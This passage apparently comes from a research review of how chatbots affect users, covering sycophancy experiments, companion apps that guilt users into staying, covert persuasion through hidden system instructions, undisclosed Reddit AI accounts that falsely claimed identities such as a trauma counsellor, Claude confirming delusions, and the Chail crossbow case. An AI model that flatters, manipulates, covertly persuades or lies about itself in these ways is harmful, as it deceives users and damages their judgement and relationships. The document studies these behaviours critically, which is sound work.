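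The researchers report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be an average gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans approved in 39% of the replies that took a side, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases. Humans approved in none, because the researchers had picked only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer.

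The Decoder describes one of these posts, from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said they asked for fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone and partly to leave people room to change their minds.

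Each participant was randomly given either an agreeable reply, which endorsed what they had done, or a critical one, which disapproved. They then rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the difference in ratings between the agreeable and critical versions, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
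|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own lives. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

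Some of this effect comes from what the chatbot asserts, since anyone who believes the claim "You did nothing wrong" will see less need to apologize. The verdict also seems to have mattered more than the tone, since warm, human-like wording made no detectable difference to how convinced people were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may have contributed.

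Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply had no detectable effect on these judgements, although they trusted the supposed person more. In the live chats, people rated the agreeable chatbot's replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. Participants often called the agreeable chatbots "objective" or "fair". This could make a chatbot's approval more powerful than a friend's, since most people know that their friends are biased in their favour.

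### Whether the critical chatbot is a fair comparison

The main dispute about these results is over what the agreeable chatbots were compared with. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that in one experiment the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a chatbot, few people who had quarrelled with a sister would have consulted such a harsh critic. They might have talked to a spouse or a friend, who could be at least as agreeable as the agreeable chatbot. The 49% figure has a similar problem, because its human responses come from advice columnists and anonymous strangers on Reddit.

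Tappin accepts that the study is well designed to compare the effects of more and less agreeable chatbots. But it can't show whether using agreeable chatbots makes people more stubborn than they would be without them. The agreeable chatbot might have made people more certain, the critical one might have made them doubt themselves, or both.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some of the same researchers later built a neutral chatbot for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It used one model call to write a reply, with no instructions to take a side, and another to remove any remaining validating language.

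In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or make them worse at taking that party's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This gives Tappin's objection some support, since it suggests that the critical chatbot may have produced a good part of the difference reported in *Science*. But blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and the study did not repeat the measure of willingness to apologize. The two chatbots might also have had similar effects because people read neutral replies as approval.

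The *Science* experiments still show that a chatbot's verdict on a private quarrel can change what people think of their own conduct and what they write to the other person. This finding is useful to developers deciding how agreeable to make a model. Hardly anyone would encounter a chatbot as critical as the one in the experiments, but the agreeable one was realistic, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

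### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, people said some form of goodbye in 12% to 23% of chats, and in more than half of some longer chats. The app therefore often has a chance to respond before the user leaves.

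The researchers collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two of them then coded the replies for six manipulative tactics.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, had none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

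The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies to keep people talking. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of those characters may be clingy because their creators wanted a possessive lover. The replies could have the same effect on a user whether or not the companies designed them for that purpose.

To measure that effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

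| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Part of the reply tested | Average stay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds |
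| Pleading or claiming to be hurt | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| None | Not applicable | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. All five tactics in the experiment kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", fits only the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.6 per person after the hint about one more thing. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds.

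The hint presupposes that Jessie has something left to say, and people stayed to hear it, although the researchers had scripted the line and Jessie had nothing particular to tell. In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained part of this reply's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that all five tactics produced. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase.

In much of the extra conversation, people were trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the chats that continued and found that about 75% of people repeated that they were going. About 43% were polite about it. When Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, the person offered to come back after eight that evening.

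The neutral reply closed the conversation while most of the others invited an answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the emotional appeal from the effect of leaving the exchange open. The most effective reply was also the least emotional of the five. A control reply such as "Was there anything else?" would show how much each effect contributed to the extra time.

The researchers tested the hint again with 1,160 people, some of whom had chatted for only five minutes beforehand and others for 15. It kept both groups chatting equally long, so the tactic doesn't depend on much of a relationship. People didn't enjoy the prospect of continuing any more after the hint than after a neutral goodbye.

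Some tactics could drive customers away. When 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges, restraint and pleading made them much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that cared only about keeping people online would therefore have good reason to choose the hint.

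### Attachment over several weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a warm manner makes people attached to a chatbot over time. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a pattern they added to its internal activity and could turn up or down. Turning it up made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, while turning it down made the model cold and formal.

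On 100-point scales, people who used a warm version of the chatbot felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used a cold version, and 10 points more understood. They were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, which suggests that the manner of the replies had its own effect. But some of the warmth came from assertions, such as the false statement that the model had had a bad day.

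At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues consider liking a chatbot less but missing it more a possible early sign of dependence, and they found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a result that is only just statistically significant.

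At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. That was about twice the rate in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups. Overall, participants said goodbye to warm and cold versions at similar rates. Extreme warmth put people off, and attachment was highest at a moderate setting, somewhat warmer than the researchers' estimate for a typical model released in 2025.

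Talking to a warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The study was large enough for its results to make a difference of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the political conversations may have helped a little.

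As in the *Science* experiments, both sides of the main comparison were artificial. Few people choose a chatbot that is colder than normal, so the results don't show how much attachment an ordinary chatbot creates compared with no chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in their own longer trial, with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. Their willingness to ask the chatbot for advice also came closer to their willingness to ask friends and family.

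The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how readily they admitted they might be wrong. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement would matter. A fall of 0.19 points under those conditions is small, although it could become important if it continued for years.

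In a separate test, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. About 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Loneliness

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group felt more need for company and support after one week and after two, but not at the end.

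Only 155 people finished this study, so it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Still, it does not support the idea that companion apps are unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had become more of a habit than Replika.

People who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger and more positive effects on their social lives. But researchers can't randomly assign how human a chatbot seems, and people inclined to see a mind in an app may also be inclined to credit it with improving their friendships. People who saw minds in the word games also reported larger effects, though the pattern was weaker.

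One strength of this study is that it included a group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. It measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but Guingrich and Graziano point out that it had no group without a chatbot.

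In shorter experiments, chatbots relieved loneliness. Tappin describes a study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. In a week-long version, people who talked to GPT-4 every day felt less lonely on most days than people who didn't.

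These results are compatible with the longer trials, because a conversation may make someone feel better that evening without making them less lonely a month later. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that mood improved more after conversations with a warm chatbot, but that this benefit shrank over the month.

### Memory and personalization

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that remembers its user creates a closer bond. In the study, run at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on the user's answers to a long survey, and a third had no information about the user.

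People noticed the personalization, but it had few of the effects the study tested for. Neither personalized version made people feel closer to the chatbot, report sharing more about themselves, feel more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, or regret what they had shared. In a final task, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalized version accepted no more of the impossible uses than people without one.

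Closeness did rise over the five days, at about the same rate in all three groups, and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalization. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where memory also had mostly null effects, though it made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100.

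The number of pieces of personal information in messages rose faster among users of the version with memory, even though those users didn't report sharing more. This result was exploratory, and the analysis didn't correct for the study's many comparisons, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, surveys may miss a change that is visible in chat logs.

After the first session, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot they had just met to know so much about them. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day. But it had the same personalization instructions as the other version, and these may have changed its manner.

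By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those in the group with memory and the group without personalization had become less comfortable asking other people, but those in the survey group were still as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so competes less with human advisers. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, the results can't show whether talking to one caused the decline.

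## Evidence from chatbots in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic of conversation. In ordinary use, people ask their own questions, and few of those touch on any particular belief that a company or government might want to promote. A chatbot with a hidden aim has to wait for a relevant question, or change the subject and risk looking odd.

Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski measured how much a chatbot could achieve by waiting. In the summer of 2026 they built their own assistant, with web search, voice and most of the other features people expect from ChatGPT. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could provide a file describing their preferences, so that the new assistant would feel more familiar.

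### Eight weeks of quiet argument

After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For 1,422 of them, chosen at random, the assistant began to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The other 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a survey chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

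The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and add a sentence or two for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

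Eight weeks of quiet arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points, and the quiet arguments shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

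Even the 0.034 effect is only just statistically significant. The researchers tested only for movement in the expected direction, and the range of effects compatible with their data runs from zero to 0.069. Their weekly surveys, which asked a single question about basic income, detected no effect. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that any effect is small than that an effect exists.

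### From everyone assigned to those who heard an argument

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the quiet-argument group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in the assistant's daily news digest and suggested topics about money on its home page. By the end, 60% of the quiet-argument group had had at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

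The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, including people to whom the assistant never mentioned basic income. To estimate the effect on people who heard the argument, the researchers counted only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, since it didn't always do so when it brought up the topic. Its remarks against basic income, for instance, often began by conceding the benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the quiet-argument group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that counted by 51 percentage points.

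Among 100 people from that group, an average shift of 0.034 adds up to 3.4. If the hidden instruction could change people only by making them hear an argument, the whole 3.4 came from the 51 people who heard one because of it. Dividing 3.4 by 51 gives about 0.067 per person, and the unrounded figures give the published estimate of 0.068.

That assumption probably isn't exactly true. Some people heard basic income mentioned without a clear argument for the assigned side, and that may have shifted their views anyway. The calculation would then attribute that shift to the 51, making 0.068 a little too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. That seems safe, since under 1% of people in the other groups heard one.

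People who did hear an argument in a quiet conversation moved about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, so the rarity of arguments doesn't fully explain the weak result. Lack of exposure accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the weaker effect of each exposure accounts for the remaining factor of five. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per quiet conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared within an answer to some other question.

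Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had had a conversation with a suitable opening in the previous 24 hours, and among them the average effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. Among those who had had one in the previous seven days, it was 0.059. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, though, and someone who talks about money the day before a survey may differ from other respondents in other ways.

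The assistant was no more persuasive with participants whose conversations gave it more openings to raise basic income. The researchers predicted the number of openings by replaying each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction and counting how often the assistant would have raised the subject. The third of participants with the highest predictions later heard an average of 1.87 arguments each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect was no larger in the highest third. The researchers suggest that passing remarks are too weak to persuade.

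However, this part of the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect an effect. Based on the experiment's averages, one extra argued conversation would have an effect of only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a comparison between two thirds of the sample. The result is consistent with repeated remarks having either no effect or effects that add up slowly.

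### What users noticed

People in the quiet-argument group were slightly more likely than those with the unmodified assistant to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 for each). Measured in standard deviations, the instruction changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of basic income.

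The damage was limited, since people's trust in the assistant didn't detectably fall and they kept sending about as many messages. They had learned from the consent form that they might see persuasive content, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. More openly persuasive replies would probably have done more damage. When the researchers generated such replies to the same opening messages, a model that predicts users' preferences scored them well below the subtler ones.

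Kalla and the other researchers recount that in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Raising a subject whatever the user asks about exposes people to it even if they would never have asked, but it is also easy to notice because the subject is unrelated to the question. There was no control group and no record of what users had believed beforehand, so the episode can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

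### When the user raises the subject

Quiet persuasion was easier in the basic-income experiment than it would normally be. People's views on the issue are easy to change, and the researchers paid participants to keep chatting and added features to steer the conversation toward money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study made an effect harder to find. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive or give them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for a month, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years. The researchers also dropped a planned second survey because the effect was so small, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted.

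A more basic limit is that the assistant only added a remark to its answers and didn't slant the answers themselves. The same team came closer to testing slanted answers in a smaller study in July, before the main experiment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to give a balanced account of social media and mental health, or to make the case for the benefits, volunteer no harms, and phrase its web searches to find favourable research.

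The one-sided version moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations further in favor of social media than the balanced one did, about five times the effect of the remarks on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Opinion shifted mainly on questions about harm. People became less sure that heavy use damages young people's mental health and that scientists agree social media is harmful.

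This is the part of the study closest to the savings reply. The comparison group also got facts about social media, so the difference comes from one-sidedness rather than from discussing the subject. But the two versions made different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate an effect beyond assertion. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the analysis, and they had told people what to talk about. Still, the persuasion was covert, and it worked considerably better once the subject had come up.

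### Undisclosed agents on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers hid from everyone on the forum that the accounts were automated. They told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the other users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken down.

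*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released, which had a median length of 226 words. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, had a language model judge them against each other, and posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the person's posting history. The agents also had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations.

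Jaidka and Ahmed coded each comment for its tactics. In about 43%, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 46% referred to the identity of the reader or of some group. Nearly 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% to formal credentials. In one comment defending the political judgement of people without degrees, the writer claims to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most analysts. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists worse cases, including agents that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

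All such claims are false when a language model makes them about itself. They are ordinary assertions, but a fact-checker reading only the comment could not tell they were false. Much of their influence would come from making the rest of the comment more credible. A reader who thinks a trauma counsellor is speaking will probably accept a statement about trauma that they would question from a stranger.

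About 93% of the agents' comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 73% also conceded something. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. The comments were more combative than human counter-arguments on the forum, and relied more on outside sources and less on experience. This seems to fit the laboratory finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information, but the figures describe only what the agents wrote, not how it affected readers.

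The comments don't show whether any of these tactics worked. Jaidka and Ahmed also coded for cues that invite mental shortcuts, and found vivid, easily recalled examples in 44% of comments, but those examples may not have persuaded the reader. The released data don't record which model wrote a comment or whether it used the poster's personal details, so nobody outside the original team can compare tailored replies with generic ones.

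The evidence of the accounts' effects comes from the deltas they received, between 6 and 12 each according to public reports. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. This ranking isn't a randomized comparison, since ordinary members choose different posts and may spend two minutes on a reply. A delta also records only that someone who had asked for counter-arguments said that one had worked. It doesn't show whether the same person would have awarded it to the next human reply, or still held the new view a week later.

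Linch thinks the experiment is in some ways more realistic than laboratory studies because it was unethical, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That is a fair point about tactics, but the experiment still lacks a comparison.

### How often people raise elections

If quiet persuasion depends on users bringing up a subject, it matters how often they do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include schoolwork and dealing with government services. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, and users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%.

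The basic-income experiment gives similar figures for a different assistant. About 0.7% of the conversations on its platform concerned the midterms. Immigration appeared in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

Interest in the 2026 midterms rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in contests that get little coverage, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing the options or deciding. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that users mostly got information rather than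 recommendations. It quotes a July *New York Times* report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out.

These percentages are shares of conversations, but a chatbot's political reach depends on how many people ask it about politics. If every user had 200 conversations during a campaign and asked about the ballot in one of them, elections would make up 0.5% of conversations, almost exactly Anthropic's September figure, even though every user had asked. The real share of users who ask is surely much lower, but it can't be determined from Anthropic's figures.

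Chatbots can also influence users who ask only for information. Someone who asks where two candidates stand on housing hasn't asked for a recommendation, but any answer involves a choice of which positions to mention and in what order.

### Signs of distorted beliefs and handed-over decisions

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment across all subjects in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

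A user's values are rarely clear from a chat log, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. When a rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

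| What Claude might distort | What counts as severe | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

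Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common of the three, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The category also includes invented information on any subject, so this is not a rate of delusion.

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

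When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing things. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking. In the severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted, asked whether they were crazy, and received replies such as "CONFIRMED". They built on each confirmation, and the story usually grew as the conversation went on. In cases involving actions, Claude typically wrote a complete script. Users asked what to text a partner, sent what Claude wrote, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted sending the messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

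A user who believes "CONFIRMED" has been misled by a false assertion. Sending a scripted message, like signing a petition on request, doesn't require the user to accept any claim, so someone checking the chatbot's statements would miss it.

The ratings are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, this counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, so the researchers regard their figures for harm that occurred as a lower bound.

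That is right about undetected cases, but even when harm is detected, Claude may not have caused it. A person who arrives convinced that the neighbours are stalking them, hears Claude agree, and then confronts the neighbours might have confronted them anyway. The log contains the agreement and perhaps the confrontation, but not what the person would have done after talking to a friend, searching the web or getting some sleep instead. The study can show how often Claude's replies looked capable of doing harm, and roughly how often harm seemed to follow, but not how much of the harm Claude caused.

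Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. This rise came shortly after the release of new Claude models, but the people leaving ratings may also have changed or become more willing to talk about their troubles. Conversations with this potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they appeared to regret got a thumbs up less often than average. People liked being told they were right, as they did in the experiments on agreement after a quarrel.

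### Whether persuasion in the wild is scarce

Chatbots persuade better than trained humans in laboratory experiments, and some writers have asked why there is so little sign of this outside the laboratory. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold. Chatbots improve on traditional campaign methods, but not dramatically. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people.

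Tadepalli looked for effects of AI campaigning in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who lost heavily, accounted for about 90% of it. If the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans might have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used a chatbot to canvass voters by text message. The chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters targeted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with it for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. Tadepalli adds that the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject failed to find real audiences, and that some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

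The polling argument is weak because other events in an election can outweigh the votes an ad campaign wins, and because a generated video isn't a conversation. The text-message figures are stronger evidence because they come from the same method that works in the laboratory, and they show that most people declined to take part. Linch trusts the faint real-world signs more than the experiments, and rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense. But Linch also suspects that experiments don't bring out everything the models can do.

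The best reply is that all of these failures involve persuaders who had to find an audience, whereas general-purpose chatbots already have one. A user who asks which book to buy, whether a partner is being unfair or how to vote on a ballot measure has already given the chatbot their attention and chosen the subject, and often has no settled view, which removes both of Simon's obstacles. This kind of influence also wouldn't appear as a late swing toward the party that bought the most ads.

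The basic-income experiment shows that even a company with a loyal audience would struggle to promote a chosen view through passing remarks. This is good evidence against the popular fear that a single hidden instruction could swing an election unnoticed. It is much weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions that users raise, where the social-media test found a larger effect. The researchers also point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

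Ballot measures and judicial races may be the exception. Even engaged voters often know little about them, and people asked Claude to help them decide on these contests more than any others. The largest shift in the open election experiments also came on a ballot measure. No one knows how much Claude's answers changed people's votes. To find out, researchers would have to give real voters randomly slanted answers just before they vote, and few universities are likely to allow that after the reaction on Reddit.

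## Court cases and reports of harm to individual users

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can encourage someone to commit murder, or what happens when it fails to talk a teenager out of suicide. The evidence about such harms therefore comes from court records, journalism and lawsuits, and its quality varies widely. An English judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence about one chatbot user, while the American lawsuits against OpenAI still consist mostly of allegations.

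### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle met Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act of 1842, and received a nine-year sentence.

The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that the man exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day, with a chatbot character called Sarai. He had created the character on Replika, a companion app he joined three weeks before his arrest. The judge described some of the messages in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

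| December 2021 | What Chail raised | Sarai's response | Apparent force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | He would probably die once he achieved his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live | Objection |
| 13th | Whether he was mad, delusional or insecure | It didn't think so | Reassurance |
| 18th and 19th | Whether it loved him only because of its programming | It was "a robot through and through", then, a day later, their love was real | Admission, then declaration of love |
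| 22nd | Whether he could go after his target earlier than planned | That would be all right | Permission |
| 24th | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death | Objection, then agreement |

Of these replies, the one on 22 December comes closest to encouraging the attack. Chail booked a train to Windsor the same day, so the reply may have brought the attempt forward. But he had begun preparing long before he created Sarai. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, and the judge found that earlier in the year he had conceived of killing the Queen. The court also heard about childhood sexual abuse, depression, isolation, failed attempts to join the armed forces, and anger over the 1919 massacre in Amritsar.

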